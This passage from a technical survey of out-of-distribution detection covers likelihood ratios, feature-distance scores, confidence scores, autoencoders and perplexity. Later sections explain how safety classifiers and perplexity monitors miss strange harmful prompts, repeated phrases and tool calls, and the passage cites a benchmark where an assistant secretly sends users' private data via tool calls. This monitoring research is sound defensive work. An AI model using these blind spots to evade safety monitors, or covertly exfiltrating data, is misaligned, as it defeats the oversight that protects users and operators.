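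Schirrmeister and colleagues trained the reference on a much broader collection, 80 Million Tiny Images. They found that Glows trained on quite different collections rank images almost identically by likelihood, with rank correlations above 0.96. Subtracting one log-likelihood from another therefore removes most of what the models have in common and leaves what is specific to the training data. The table shows the AUROC for a Glow scored against different references. LSUN contains photographs of scenes such as rooms and buildings.

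| Trained on | Tested on | No reference | PNG | Broad Glow | Broad PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.088 | 0.754 | 0.939 | 0.166 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.517 | 0.573 | 0.668 | 0.534 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.693 | 0.836 | 0.892 | 0.168 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.983 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

PixelCNN++ assigns photographs higher likelihoods than Glow does, yet it is a very poor reference for a Glow trained on CIFAR-10. Its advantage over Glow is large for CIFAR-10 photographs and smaller for house numbers (SVHN), so the ratio makes the photographs look stranger. A reference of the same design as the model has similar strengths and weaknesses, which cancel in the ratio. When PixelCNN++ was both model and reference, the AUROC for SVHN was 0.944.

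Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh use a reference model that requires no extra data. It is an autoregressive model trained on the same images as the main model, but it predicts each pixel only from neighbours up to three pixels away. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the main model uses 3.12 bits per dimension and the local model 3.25, a difference of about 400 bits per image. Both use 2.13 bits per dimension on house numbers (SVHN), and the main model uses only 0.02 fewer on faces (CelebA). What the main model learned about larger shapes evidently helps with the kind of photograph it was trained on, but hardly at all with others. Comparing the two models gives AUROCs of 0.969 for SVHN and 0.949 for CelebA.

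This score appears to saturate. Images whose larger shapes don't help the full model score near zero, whether they are slightly or wildly unfamiliar. The score can still trigger an alarm, since ordinary photographs score well below zero. But as the neighbourhood grows, the reference turns into the full model and the score approaches zero for every image.

### Corrections can spoil a detector that worked

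Most of these tests focus on cases where plain likelihood fails. Kamkari and colleagues also tested the reverse case, where the model trains on simple images and the strange images are more complex. They compared the compressor and background-model corrections with their own method, using the same flow for every method.

Their method combines the likelihood with their estimate of an image's local intrinsic dimension, which is low for simple images. It has two thresholds:

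1. Flag the input if its likelihood is low.
2. If its likelihood is high but its estimated dimension is low, flag it too, because the model puts almost no probability in that region.
3. Let it pass only if both are high.

| Trained on | Tested on | Likelihood | Compressor | Background model | Likelihood and dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.835 | 0.299 | 0.936 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.391 | 0.479 | 0.396 | 0.655 |
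| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.939 | 0.666 | 0.951 |
| FashionMNIST | Omniglot | 0.085 | 0.935 | 0.639 | 0.864 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.771 | 0.302 | 0.987 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.996 | 0.639 | 0.099 | 0.996 |

In the last two rows, plain likelihood is nearly perfect and both corrections make detection worse. A model trained on house numbers needs many bits to encode photographs, but photographs also make large compressed files. Subtracting the file size therefore removes much of the difference that made them easy to detect. Kamkari and colleagues varied the correction's weight and found that weights that help in one direction hurt in the other. The table uses the best weights they found.

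Kim and Yoon found the same problem with ResFlow, though not for every pair of datasets. With a model trained on MNIST, the AUROC for FashionMNIST dropped from 0.979 to 0.341 with the PNG correction and to 0.087 with a background model. With a model trained on SVHN, the PNG correction barely lowered the AUROC for CIFAR-10, which was still 0.991.

Kamkari and colleagues compute AUROC in a way that guarantees the two-threshold method never does worse than likelihood in these tests. For each pair of datasets, they try many combinations of thresholds and keep the best recall at each false positive rate. These combinations include using likelihood alone, because a low enough dimension threshold flags nothing. In deployment, an engineer has to set both thresholds without seeing the strange inputs, and a dimension threshold that catches images of house numbers will also flag some simple but ordinary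 photographs.

The dimension estimate has the same weakness as other measures of complexity. Used alone, with low dimensions counting as strange, it has an AUROC of 0.936 for SVHN under a CIFAR-10 model and 0.014 for CIFAR-10 under an SVHN model. Combining it with likelihood works in both directions but doesn't help with images of similar complexity. For CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, the combined AUROC is 0.562.

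### Adding noise to unfamiliar images

Kim and Yoon leave the likelihood as it is and change the input. Since house numbers have too little entropy to look strange, the method adds random noise to raise it, and adds more to images that seem less familiar:

1. Pass every training image through ResNet-152, a classifier pretrained on ImageNet, and store its features.
2. For a new image, find λ, the highest cosine similarity between its features and any stored ones.
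3. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.4 × (1 − λ), where pixel values run from 0 to 1.
4. Use the negative log-likelihood of the noisy image as the anomaly score.

An image with a similarity of 0.95 gets noise of 0.02, or about 5 grey levels out of 256. At a similarity of 0.7 the noise is 0.12, or about 31 grey levels.

With ResFlow, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN rises from 0.026 to 0.992, and for CIFAR-10 against CelebA from 0.635 to 0.983. Unlike the corrections that use a reference, the method does not worsen detection on the reverse pairs, where every AUROC stays above 0.999.

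However, the likelihood seems to contribute little to these results. Using the similarity λ directly as the score does at least as well on nine of the ten pairs of datasets, with 0.995 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Kim and Yoon also scored the noise alone, without the image, and got 0.994. So the flow is mainly measuring how much noise the method added, which is determined by the similarity.

To show that the likelihood can improve detection, they replaced λ with random numbers that separate ordinary from strange images only moderately well, with an AUROC of about 0.76. For a model trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, the full method reached 0.816. But the likelihood alone had an AUROC of 0.997, so adding the poor similarity signal made detection worse.

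Tests on damaged MNIST digits show a further limit. Fog, stripes and random speckle were easy to detect, with AUROCs above 0.99, but rotated digits reached only 0.618 and sheared ones 0.698. The similarity alone did about as badly. Rotation changes a digit's shape but hardly changes its complexity, and it doesn't change these features much either.

### Inputs that both models code equally badly

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem explain what a ratio can and can't fix. When a source q provides the inputs, the average score against a reference r is

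E_q[log₂ (r(x)/p(x))] = D(q‖p) − D(q‖r)

The entropy of the inputs cancels, which removes the main reason plain images scored as ordinary. If both models assign densities, the effect of a change of units also cancels. The remaining score compares how badly the model and the reference fit the inputs.

For ordinary inputs that the model fits well, D(q‖p) is close to zero, so the average score is about minus the reference's excess code length. A strange source gets the same average if the reference does worse than the model on it by the same margin. In the invented example, the model needed 3.5 bits for the ordinary photograph and the compressor needed 4.5. A strange, intricate image that takes them 5.5 and 6.5 bits also scores −1.0 and passes as ordinary, although a monitor using plain likelihood would have flagged it.

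Scoring images of clothing with a digit model and a PNG correction may be an example of this, since clothing is more complex than digits for both the model and the PNG compressor. A reference model trained on everyday photographs might fail in the same way on medical scans or radar images if neither it nor the main model has learned anything useful about them.

Images with familiar texture and unfamiliar content also pass the monitor. Both models encode them about as well as ordinary inputs, so neither uses extra bits that could be compared. The weak CIFAR-100 results fit this description. A broad reference model of the right design helps somewhat, but even the broad Glow reached only 0.668.

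### What a text compressor would measure

For text, the obvious compressor is gzip, which replaces repeated strings with pointers to earlier copies and gives common symbols shorter codes. Word order has little effect on the compressed size. In *The Efficiency Gap in Byte Modeling* (2026), randomly shuffling all the tokens reduced compressibility under the same algorithm by only 6.9%, compared with 19.3% for shuffling individual bytes.

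A gzip correction, which subtracts gzip's bits per character from the language model's, would probably catch a page with one word repeated. The model soon predicts each repetition almost perfectly, so the page compresses to close to zero bits per character with either the model or gzip. The model compresses normal text much better than gzip does. *LLMZip* (2023) reports 0.71 bits per character for the language model LLaMA-7B, while *Data compression and learning in time sequences analysis* gives about 2 for a zip program. Normal text would then score around −1.3 and the repeated word near zero, which is high enough to flag.

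The correction would also depend on the text's length. Programs like gzip compress short texts poorly, and their estimates approach a text's true entropy very slowly as the text grows. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), gzip compressed human writing to 54% of its original size, or about 4.3 bits per character if each original character takes 8 bits. A threshold fitted on long documents might miss strange text in short prompts, because gzip's poor compression of short prompts lowers their corrected scores.

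File size also does not show whether a sentence makes sense, what it is about or whether its subject appeared in the language model's training data. Correcting for it can even distort comparisons between normal texts. In the same paper, machine-written text had lower perplexity than human text under GPT-2, 30.2 against 40.0, but it compressed less well, to 58.7% of its original size. If a token averages four characters, the machine text scores about 0.1 bits per character lower under GPT-2, and the gzip correction lowers its score by a further 0.37 bits. Most of the difference in the corrected score would then come from gzip.

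A second language model would be a stronger reference. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) found that large language models compress several types of data well if the model's own size isn't counted. But the score would depend on what the reference had learned, and text that both models predict equally well would still pass.

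## Do scores taken from a classifier's features and outputs also fall?

Likelihood and compressed size both depend on how predictable an input is. Anomaly scores can instead use the features a classifier computes on the way to an answer, or its confidence in that answer. These scores can also fall as inputs get stranger. Which of them fall depends on whether strange inputs activate the network weakly or strongly.

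### Distance in units of spread

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features are from the average training features, in units of the spread in each direction. Its square is

d²(x) = (φ(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ)

Here φ(x) is the input's list of features, usually from the last layer before the output, and μ is the average of these lists over the training data. The matrix Σ records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. If the features vary independently, d² is what you get by taking the number of standard deviations each feature is from its mean, squaring it, and adding up the results.

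Suppose a classifier has two features, with a training mean of (10, 0) and standard deviations of 4 and 1. If the features follow a bell curve, a threshold of 9.21 on the squared distance gives a 1% false positive rate.

| Input | Features | Squared distance | Flagged? | Angle from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | (10, 0) | 0 | no | 0° |
| Mildly odd | (10, 4) | 16 | yes | 22° |
| Extreme | (1, 1) | 6.1 | no | 45° |
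| No activation at all | (0, 0) | 6.25 | no | none |

The mildly odd input is four standard deviations out in the second direction, so the detector flags it. The extreme input barely activates the network, so its squared distance is (9/4)² + 1² = 6.1, and it passes.

The extreme input passes because the length of the feature vector (the feature norm) varies so much among ordinary inputs that even a vector of zeros is only 2.5 standard deviations from the mean. If the first standard deviation were 2 instead of 4, the extreme input would score 21.3 and trigger the alarm. A modest loss of activation can hide an input. For example, shrinking the mildly odd input's feature vector by about a quarter, without changing its direction, brings the input's score under the threshold.

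Dividing every feature vector by its norm keeps only its direction. The extreme input is then 45 degrees from the mean and the mildly odd one 22, so the extreme input correctly scores higher again. But the detector needs a new threshold, and short ordinary vectors vary widely in direction. In this example, about 3% of ordinary inputs are more than 22 degrees from the mean, so an angle threshold that flags 1% of ordinary inputs would still miss the mildly odd input.

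### Why strange inputs can have small features

Kang and colleagues found that as inputs get stranger, a network's output often drifts towards one fixed output, close to the one that would give the lowest average training loss if the network ignored its input. For a classifier trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, that output gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training data. With ten equally common classes, each gets 10%.

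Each layer of a network multiplies the incoming features by a matrix of weights and adds a bias, a list of constants that is the same for every input. Kang and colleagues explain the drift in these steps:

1. Training makes the weights sensitive to a small set of directions, the ones that training inputs occupy.
2. The features of a strange input lie partly outside those directions, so the multiplication shrinks them.
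3. Each further layer shrinks them more.
4. The biases, which have not shrunk, determine most of the output.

In tests on rotated MNIST digits and noisy CIFAR-10 images, as the rotation or noise increased, less of each feature vector lay in the sensitive directions, and the features in later layers got smaller. Setting the features near the end of the network to zero, so that only the biases remained, produced an output that nearly matched the best constant guess. An ImageNet classifier showed the same pattern with sketches and artistic renditions.

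The drift appeared across eight datasets. Seven contain images: CIFAR-10 with artificial corruptions, ImageNet with sketches and renditions, furniture in different visual styles, skin lesions from patients in different countries, blurred faces, and two collections where familiar classes contain unfamiliar subtypes. The eighth contains Amazon reviews by new users. The average prediction came closer to the constant guess the more easily a separate classifier could distinguish the test set from the training data.

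The classifier's outputs may have been shrinking to zero, which looks much the same as moving toward its best constant guess. Networks that predict a number along with its uncertainty can help distinguish the two, because their best constant guess has a large uncertainty. Their predicted uncertainty grew on strange inputs, which suggests that their outputs were moving toward that guess.

The evidence for text is weaker. To increase the shift in the Amazon data, Kang and colleagues kept only the new reviews that the model had misclassified. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone could produce some of the drift.

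There were exceptions among images too. Kang and colleagues altered MNIST digits with an adversarial method, which changes pixels to increase the classifier's error as much as possible. The altered digits produced larger features than the originals, and predictions further from the constant guess. Networks that estimate age from a photograph drifted as expected on blurred faces, but impulse noise, which sets scattered pixels to extreme values, made the features larger and the predicted ages higher. The researchers suspect that the network responded to the rough texture as it would to wrinkles.

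The theoretical analysis covers a simplified case, deep networks whose inputs have a limited size. Training drives each layer towards responding to a single direction, so an input that misses that direction at any layer loses nearly all its signal. The analysis doesn't show how often strange inputs miss that direction.

### The effect on a safety classifier

Kang and colleagues did not test a classifier that labels prompts safe or unsafe. If its output drifts in the same way, it will move toward the best constant guess. When 5% of the training examples are unsafe, that guess is a 0.05 probability of harm. As log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of harm divided by the probability of safety, this is ln(0.05/0.95) = −2.94.

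A plainly harmful prompt adds a signal of 5.89, which brings the log-odds to 2.94 and the probability to 0.95. Stranger versions of the same request lose some of that signal:

| Signal left | Log-odds of harm | Probability of harm | One minus the highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.94 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 75% | 1.47 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 25% | −1.47 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
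| None | −2.94 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The probability of harm falls from each row to the next, although the request is equally harmful in every row. With a threshold of 0.3, the classifier catches the version of the request with half the signal but misses the version with a quarter.

The last column uses low confidence as an anomaly score, following Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline. The score rises to 0.50, then falls back to its starting value because the classifier ends up confident that the prompt is safe. With ten equally common classes, the same loss of signal would raise the score to 0.9, where it would stay. The mix of labels in the training data can therefore affect whether a confidence score falls or levels off.

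Training on equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts moves the constant guess to 0.5, which helps if the threshold stays at 0.3. But in the ideal case, rebalancing adds the same 2.94 to the log-odds of every prompt, including the safe ones. An engineer who resets the threshold to keep the old false positive rate raises it by 2.94 in log-odds too, so the monitor still misses the strange harmful prompts.

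Kang and colleagues suggest choosing what the network predicts so that its constant guess is cautious. In one experiment, an agent could label an image or abstain. It scored 1 point for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. They trained a network to predict the reward of each action. With ten equally common classes, a blind guess at a label scores 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points on average, so the agent should abstain when the network has no information about the input. On four datasets, the agent abstained more often as the images got stranger, while an ordinary classifier almost never did.

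A safety classifier could predict the losses from blocking and allowing a prompt. If a missed harm is 100 times as bad as a wrongly blocked prompt, then blindly allowing a prompt has an average loss of 0.05 × 100 = 5 and blindly blocking it has an average loss of 0.95, so the system would block it. It would also block harmless prompts that were equally strange. This is equivalent to setting the table's threshold at about 0.01, below the 0.05 to which scores for very strange prompts drift.

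### Small features in ImageNet classifiers

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, tested distance scores on 44 publicly available image classifiers. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the standard detector computes a separate mean μ_c for each class c and uses the nearest one:

score(x) = min over c of (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

All classes share one matrix Σ, averaged over the training images. In SwinV2-B, a classifier with 1,024 features in its last layer, both ordinary and strange images consistently got low anomaly scores when their feature norms were small and high scores when the norms were large.

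Müller and Hein tested whether the norm was responsible by multiplying the features of the strange images by a constant, which changed each vector's length but not its direction. They left the features of the ordinary images unchanged. The detector caught every strange image when the vectors were twice their original length, and missed every one when they were about half that length or all zero.

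A vector of zeros can pass as ordinary because of how the detector measures spread. By the definition of Σ, the squared distance of the training images from their own class means averages exactly 1,024 in SwinV2-B. A zero vector therefore looks ordinary if its squared distance from any of the 1,000 class means is about 1,024 or less. Large differences in norm make this more likely, because they inflate Σ in the directions along which features grow and shrink. Müller and Hein drew artificial features from the Gaussian distributions that the detector had fitted and found that their norms varied little, while the norms of real features varied far more, both between classes and within them.

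To address this, they divide every feature vector by its norm before computing the means, the covariance and the distances. They set the threshold to flag 5% of ordinary images and counted the strange images it missed. For SwinV2-B, normalisation cut the share missed from 58.2% to 31.3% on NINCO, a collection of 5,879 photographs. Across all 44 classifiers and five test collections, the average share missed fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, and 41 classifiers improved. Two of the three exceptions used a training recipe called augreg, which already produces features with similar norms.

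NINCO is a cleaner test than the other collections because Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected each of its photographs to make sure it showed nothing from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They also inspected samples from older collections and found ImageNet objects in 41.6% of the images from SSB-hard and 25.6% of those from Textures. The average of five collections includes both, so even a perfect detector would appear to miss many of their images.

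### Seventeen tests that ought to be easy

Bitterwolf and colleagues also made 17 sets of 400 artificial images that any good detector should catch, which they call OOD unit tests. A detector fails a test if it misses more than 10% of the images. The sets are:

- **Plain images:** black, white, random shades of grey, and random single colours.
- **Stripes:** three stripes in random colours, three in fully saturated colours, many horizontal stripes, and many vertical ones.
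- **Noise:** uniform noise, Gaussian noise, noise with every colour value fully on or off, and ImageNet photographs with their pixels shuffled.
- **Blurred patterns:** three kinds of smoothed noise, blurred versions of the shuffled photographs, and bright blobs on black.

The table shows the percentage of images missed in six of the tests. The ViT and one ConvNeXt were trained first on ImageNet-21k, a larger image collection, and then on ImageNet. Cosine similarity compares only the directions of feature vectors.

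| Classifier and score | Black | White | Grey | Single colour | Horizontal stripes | On-or-off noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet only, Mahalanobis | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87.5 | 100 |
| ConvNeXt, pretrained, Mahalanobis | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2.8 | 0 | 42.5 |
| ConvNeXt, pretrained, low confidence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13.5 | 0 |
| ConvNeXt, pretrained, cosine similarity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
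| ViT, pretrained, Mahalanobis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even tests that look redundant can give opposite results. The pretrained ConvNeXt, for example, accepts every grey rectangle but almost no coloured ones. The plain Mahalanobis score failed more than one test on at least 21 of the 26 classifiers that Bitterwolf and colleagues examined, while cosine similarity did so on only seven.

Good results on photographs don't predict good results on these tests. The relative Mahalanobis distance, a variant that subtracts the distance to the overall training mean, was among the most consistent methods on NINCO, but it also failed several tests on at least 21 classifiers. A detector can also pass these tests and still miss photographs. The pretrained ViT with a Mahalanobis score was the best combination on NINCO and caught every image in the table, but it missed 98% of photographs of the Galápagos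 fur seal. The classifier usually mistook the seals for sea lions, which are one of ImageNet's classes.

Müller and Hein link the failures to small feature norms, because images with little variation tend to produce weak activations. They report that the plain Mahalanobis score failed 5 of the 17 tests on a ConvNeXtV2, 10 on a SwinV2 and 14 on a ViT pretrained on image-caption pairs. After normalisation, all three models passed every test.

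Those are favourable examples. Across all 39 classifiers, normalising the score reduced the average number of failed tests from 9.1 to 3.3, but 20 classifiers still failed at least one. Failures fell only from 16 to 15 for a plain ConvNeXt and rose from 14 to 15 for DeiT3-B. Most of the 20 had been trained only on ImageNet, without pretraining on a larger dataset.

The drift that Kang and colleagues describe may explain some of the remaining failures. If the biases determine most of the features, strange inputs that are very different from each other have features pointing in nearly the same direction. Normalisation makes these inputs easy to catch if that direction is far from every class mean, but it can't help if the direction is close to a class mean. In the two-feature example, an extreme input with features (1, 0) points exactly towards the mean and would score zero after normalisation.

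### Unfamiliar photographs can have larger features

A detector could treat small norms as suspicious, but OOD inputs don't consistently have smaller norms. Müller and Hein found that, in the classifiers they examined, NINCO photographs often had larger norms than ordinary ImageNet photographs, while artificial noise images tended to have smaller ones. Park and colleagues had reported in 2023 that OOD inputs usually have smaller norms, a result Müller and Hein attribute to simple networks with unusually long training.

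Both kinds of result make sense if the norm is larger when an image contains more of what the network has learned to detect. A photograph of an unfamiliar seal contains fur, eyes and water, while a sketch has less of this texture and a black frame has none. In that case, the norm would rise and then fall as inputs went from familiar photographs to unfamiliar ones to blank frames, and an unnormalised distance score might do the same. This is a guess from averages over separate collections, and many NINCO photographs still had small norms in SwinV2-B and went undetected.

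Larger norms make scores based on the output less reliable. The energy score is the negative logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the classifier's raw outputs, so it falls when those outputs grow. That may be why, in the *ICONIC-444* tests of food classifiers, the energy score detected unrelated photographs less well than it detected pieces of glass or stone.

Distance scores seem to work better on photographs when the features come from larger models. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) used features from existing models without training the models further, and computed a single mean because it had no class labels. With CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data, CIFAR-100 images were further from the mean in the large version of DINOv3, an image model, than in the small version.

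They compared this with a detector that looks at features in a different way. It trains a small diffusion model on ordinary features and computes

T = (slope of the log density)² / curvature of the log density

For a standard Gaussian in n dimensions, T equals the squared length of the feature vector divided by n, so it is near 1 for ordinary samples and 0 at the centre. Like density of states estimation, the detector flags any rare value, whether high or low. Which detector did better depended on the dataset for smaller or older models, but the difference nearly disappeared with the largest image and language models. However, CIFAR-100 is near-OOD for a model of CIFAR-10, so the outward movement of CIFAR-100 images doesn't show where a blank frame would fall in a larger model's feature space.

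### Confidence that grows without limit

Far enough from the training data, the output of many networks does the opposite of drifting to a constant guess. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, summarise a 2019 result by Hein and colleagues that networks built from ReLU units can become arbitrarily confident. A ReLU unit passes positive numbers on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If an input x is multiplied by a growing number t, every unit eventually stays on or off for good. From then on, the network is a straight-line function of t:

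f(t·x) = t·a + b

The list a contains the slope of each class's output along that direction, and b is constant. Unless the two largest slopes are equal, the gap between the top class and the others grows linearly with t. Confidence depends exponentially on that gap. With two classes, b equal to zero and a gap of 0.5t, the confidence is 62% at t = 1, 99.3% at t = 10 and almost 100% at t = 100.

An anomaly score based on low confidence therefore falls to zero as the input moves away. If the features grow in proportion to t as well, the squared Mahalanobis distance grows roughly with t², so the two scores move in opposite directions:

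| Features of strange inputs | Mahalanobis distance | Low confidence, equally common classes |
|---|---|---|
| Shrink | can fall | rises, then levels off |
| Grow | rises | falls |

The pretrained ConvNeXt fits the upper row. Its Mahalanobis score missed every black, white and grey image, but its confidence score detected them all.

Which row applies depends partly on whether the inputs can grow without limit. Pixel values have a fixed maximum, so multiplying a photograph's values by 100 would not produce a valid image. Text has a similar limit, since a language model looks up each token's numbers in a fixed table. The analysis by Kang and colleagues also assumes inputs of limited size. Tabular data such as sensor readings or bank transactions has no such limit. If a faulty sensor reports a temperature a thousand times too high, the straight-line formula is the better guide.

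A limit on the inputs prevents features from growing without bound, but it doesn't guarantee that they shrink. The features of the adversarial digits and the faces with impulse noise grew, even though these were valid images.

The straight-line result is about ReLU, but many current models use smoother units such as GELU, which levels off at zero for large negative inputs and approaches a straight line for large positive ones. Rocha and colleagues measured a network of GELU units that kept growing in both directions, even though each unit flattens on one side. On a synthetic problem, they also found that ensembles made confident errors on inputs far from the training data.

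### Autoencoders and distant inputs

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from that code. Engineers train it on ordinary data and expect it to rebuild unfamiliar inputs badly, so they use the reconstruction error, the distance between the input and the rebuilt version, as the anomaly score.

That expectation can fail even for a simple autoencoder. Suppose the training data are points close to the diagonal line y = x, with both coordinates between −3 and 3. The best linear autoencoder with a one-number code stores each point's position along the diagonal and reconstructs the point on that line.

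| Input | Rebuilt as | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | (2, 2) | 0 |
| (2, 0) | (1, 1) | 1.41 |
| (100, 100) | (100, 100) | 0 |
| (100, 98) | (99, 99) | 1.41 |

The point (100, 100) is far outside the training data, but the autoencoder reconstructs it with zero error because the error measures only distance from the line. ReLU autoencoders can do the same because they also extrapolate linearly far from the data, though their extrapolation won't necessarily reproduce the input.

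Faint inputs can also score low. If a ReLU autoencoder has no biases, multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. Halving an image's contrast around the zero point therefore halves the reconstruction error, and an image with no contrast has an error of zero. The score falls as the image fades, much as likelihood scores did when Nalisnick and colleagues faded their images to grey. Biases break this exact proportion, so a real autoencoder might not show the same fall.

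Reconstruction also depends on the size of the code. An autoencoder with a very large code can learn to copy anything, while one with a very small code rebuilds even ordinary inputs badly. Barkley and colleagues note that reconstruction methods are sensitive to code size. The size is hard to choose well without examples of the strange inputs, because the best linear autoencoder with a larger code always rebuilds the ordinary data at least as accurately as the best one with a smaller code.

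## When does a language model find strange text unsurprising?

Strange text can be easy to predict, which gives it a low perplexity. Examples include a phrase repeated many times and a message in a rigid format. Perplexity is also an average, so a short strange passage in a long ordinary text may barely raise it.

### Surprise, token by token

To score a text, the model reads its tokens in order. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The detector looks up the probability p of the token that actually comes next and records its surprise, −ln p. Tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.0001 have surprises of 0.1, 3.0 and 9.2. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average surprise.

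Suppose the eight tokens of an ordinary answer have surprises of 3.0, 2.5, 3.2, 0.8, 2.6, 1.5, 0.9 and 1.5. They add up to 16, so the average is 2.0 and the perplexity is e², about 7.4. Suppose also that a garbled string of the same length has an average surprise of 9.0.

A third text repeats a four-token phrase 20 times. The first copy has a total surprise of 12, the second 4, the third 2 and each later copy 0.4. The last text is a tool call, a fixed-format message used to run a program. Sixteen of its 20 tokens are brackets, quotation marks and field names, with a surprise of 0.05 each. The other four are the tool's name and its input values, and their surprises total 11.2.

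| Text | Tokens | Total surprise | Average surprise | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 8 | 16 | 2.0 | 7.4 |
| Garbled string | 8 | 72 | 9.0 | 8,103 |
| Phrase repeated 20 times | 80 | 24.8 | 0.31 | 1.4 |
| Tool call | 20 | 12 | 0.6 | 1.8 |

A detector with a perplexity threshold of 30 flags only the garbled string. The repeated phrase has a perplexity of 20 after one copy, 7.4 after two, 2.6 after five and 1.4 after twenty, so the score falls as the text gets stranger. In the tool call, the four tokens that carry the content would have a perplexity of 16 on their own, more than twice that of the ordinary answer, but the predictable formatting tokens lower the overall score. People can also deliberately choose inputs that score low, so low perplexity is not evidence that a text is safe.

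### Each repetition makes the next one more likely

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that each time they repeated a phrase in a language model's input, the model assigned a higher probability to the next repetition. This happened with the vast majority of the phrases they tested, whatever their length, and even with randomly sampled ones. They were studying why language models write badly when a program searches for the most probable continuation. With GPT-2 Large, such a search produced the name of a Mexican university over and over. Human writing alternates between predictable and surprising words, so a person would not write the most probable long text.

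Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in *Learning to Break the Loop*, using a 750-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia articles. They took 1,000 sentences each from Wikipedia, books and a random token generator, and repeated every sentence 100 times. After one repetition, the model assigned more than 90% of the tokens a higher probability than it had the first time. The average probability then rose almost without interruption until it levelled off. It rose faster and reached a higher level for sentences that were more probable at the start. Such text was very rare in the training data, since sentences are immediately repeated at a rate of only about 0.02% in this kind of Wikipedia data.

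Repeating a text raises the probability a language model assigns to it, and the effect is stronger in larger models. When Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, repeated "Answer is A" to LLaMA-7B, the probability of "A" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. They also tested models with up to 65 billion parameters on sentences of random tokens, which went from a probability close to zero to highly probable after repetition.

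Yan and colleagues trace language models' tendency to predict repeated words back to ordinary text. In 5.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, the more often a word had already appeared in a passage, the more likely it was to appear again. Learning this pattern helps a model predict normal articles, but the model also applies it to text no person would write.

Newer systems behave the same way. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) tested two models that can listen and speak at the same time. The more often the researchers inserted the word "purple", which had not come up before, the more often the models said it in the next 20 seconds. *DharmaOCR* (2026) describes the same feedback loop in models that read text from images, and argues that the method of choosing the next token is not the only cause.

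Those experiments measured probabilities but did not test detection. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He (2021) tested perplexity as an anomaly score on sentence pairs from MNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. They tuned GPT-2 on ordinary pairs and scored altered or artificial ones. The table compares the AUROC of perplexity with that of a classifier's low confidence and of a simple word-count model trained on examples of the strange pairs.

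| Strange pairs | Perplexity | Low confidence | Trained on examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word misspelled | 0.439 | 0.577 | 0.984 |
| "and true is true" added once | 0.424 | 0.617 | 0.998 |
| "and true is true" added five times | 0.196 | 0.516 | 1.000 |
| Numerical reasoning, with much repeated wording | 0.275 | 0.758 | 0.997 |
| Second sentence copies the first but reverses one word's meaning | 0.045 | 0.553 | 0.973 |
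| Sentences from templates, with much shared wording | 0.983 | 0.550 | 1.000 |

Adding the phrase five times made the pairs look much more ordinary than adding it once. The number of copies may not be the only cause, because the single phrase went into the second sentence and the five copies went into the first. The misspelled pairs also scored slightly below normal, although a misspelling should raise surprise, so values just above 0.4 may partly reflect how the test sets were built. That is unlikely to explain values as low as 0.196 and 0.045.

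The last row is an exception. Its pairs also share most of their words, but perplexity detected them almost perfectly, perhaps because the sentences were unusual enough to outweigh the repetition.

### Fixed formats leave little to predict

A language model can learn a completely new format from the text it is scoring. A template, for example, repeats some tokens and changes others. Yan and colleagues imitated this by repeating a sentence, keeping a few tokens in place and replacing the rest with new random tokens in each copy. When they kept two neighbouring tokens, the probability the model assigned to the second rose from about 0 to 0.4 within several copies. When other tokens separated the two, it rose to about 0.2, regardless of the distance. The effect was stronger when they kept four tokens or used a larger model.

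In another experiment, they gave LLaMA-65B several solved multiple-choice exam questions followed by one to answer. They masked the questions and answer options in the solved examples but left the option letters and the word "Answer:". The model was still just as likely to respond with one of the letters A to D. When they replaced the letters and the word "Answer:" with equivalents, that probability dropped sharply. The kind of token the model predicted next depended on the format of the examples and almost not at all on their content.

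The same should apply to program code and tool calls, because their format also dictates many of their tokens, but these experiments used ordinary sentences, exam questions and random tokens. This matters for monitors because a harmful tool call may differ from a harmless one only in a recipient's address. The benchmark by Feng and colleagues includes perplexity among its detectors and has a test set where an assistant secretly makes tool calls, some of which send a user's private data to third parties.

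### How far the image findings carry over

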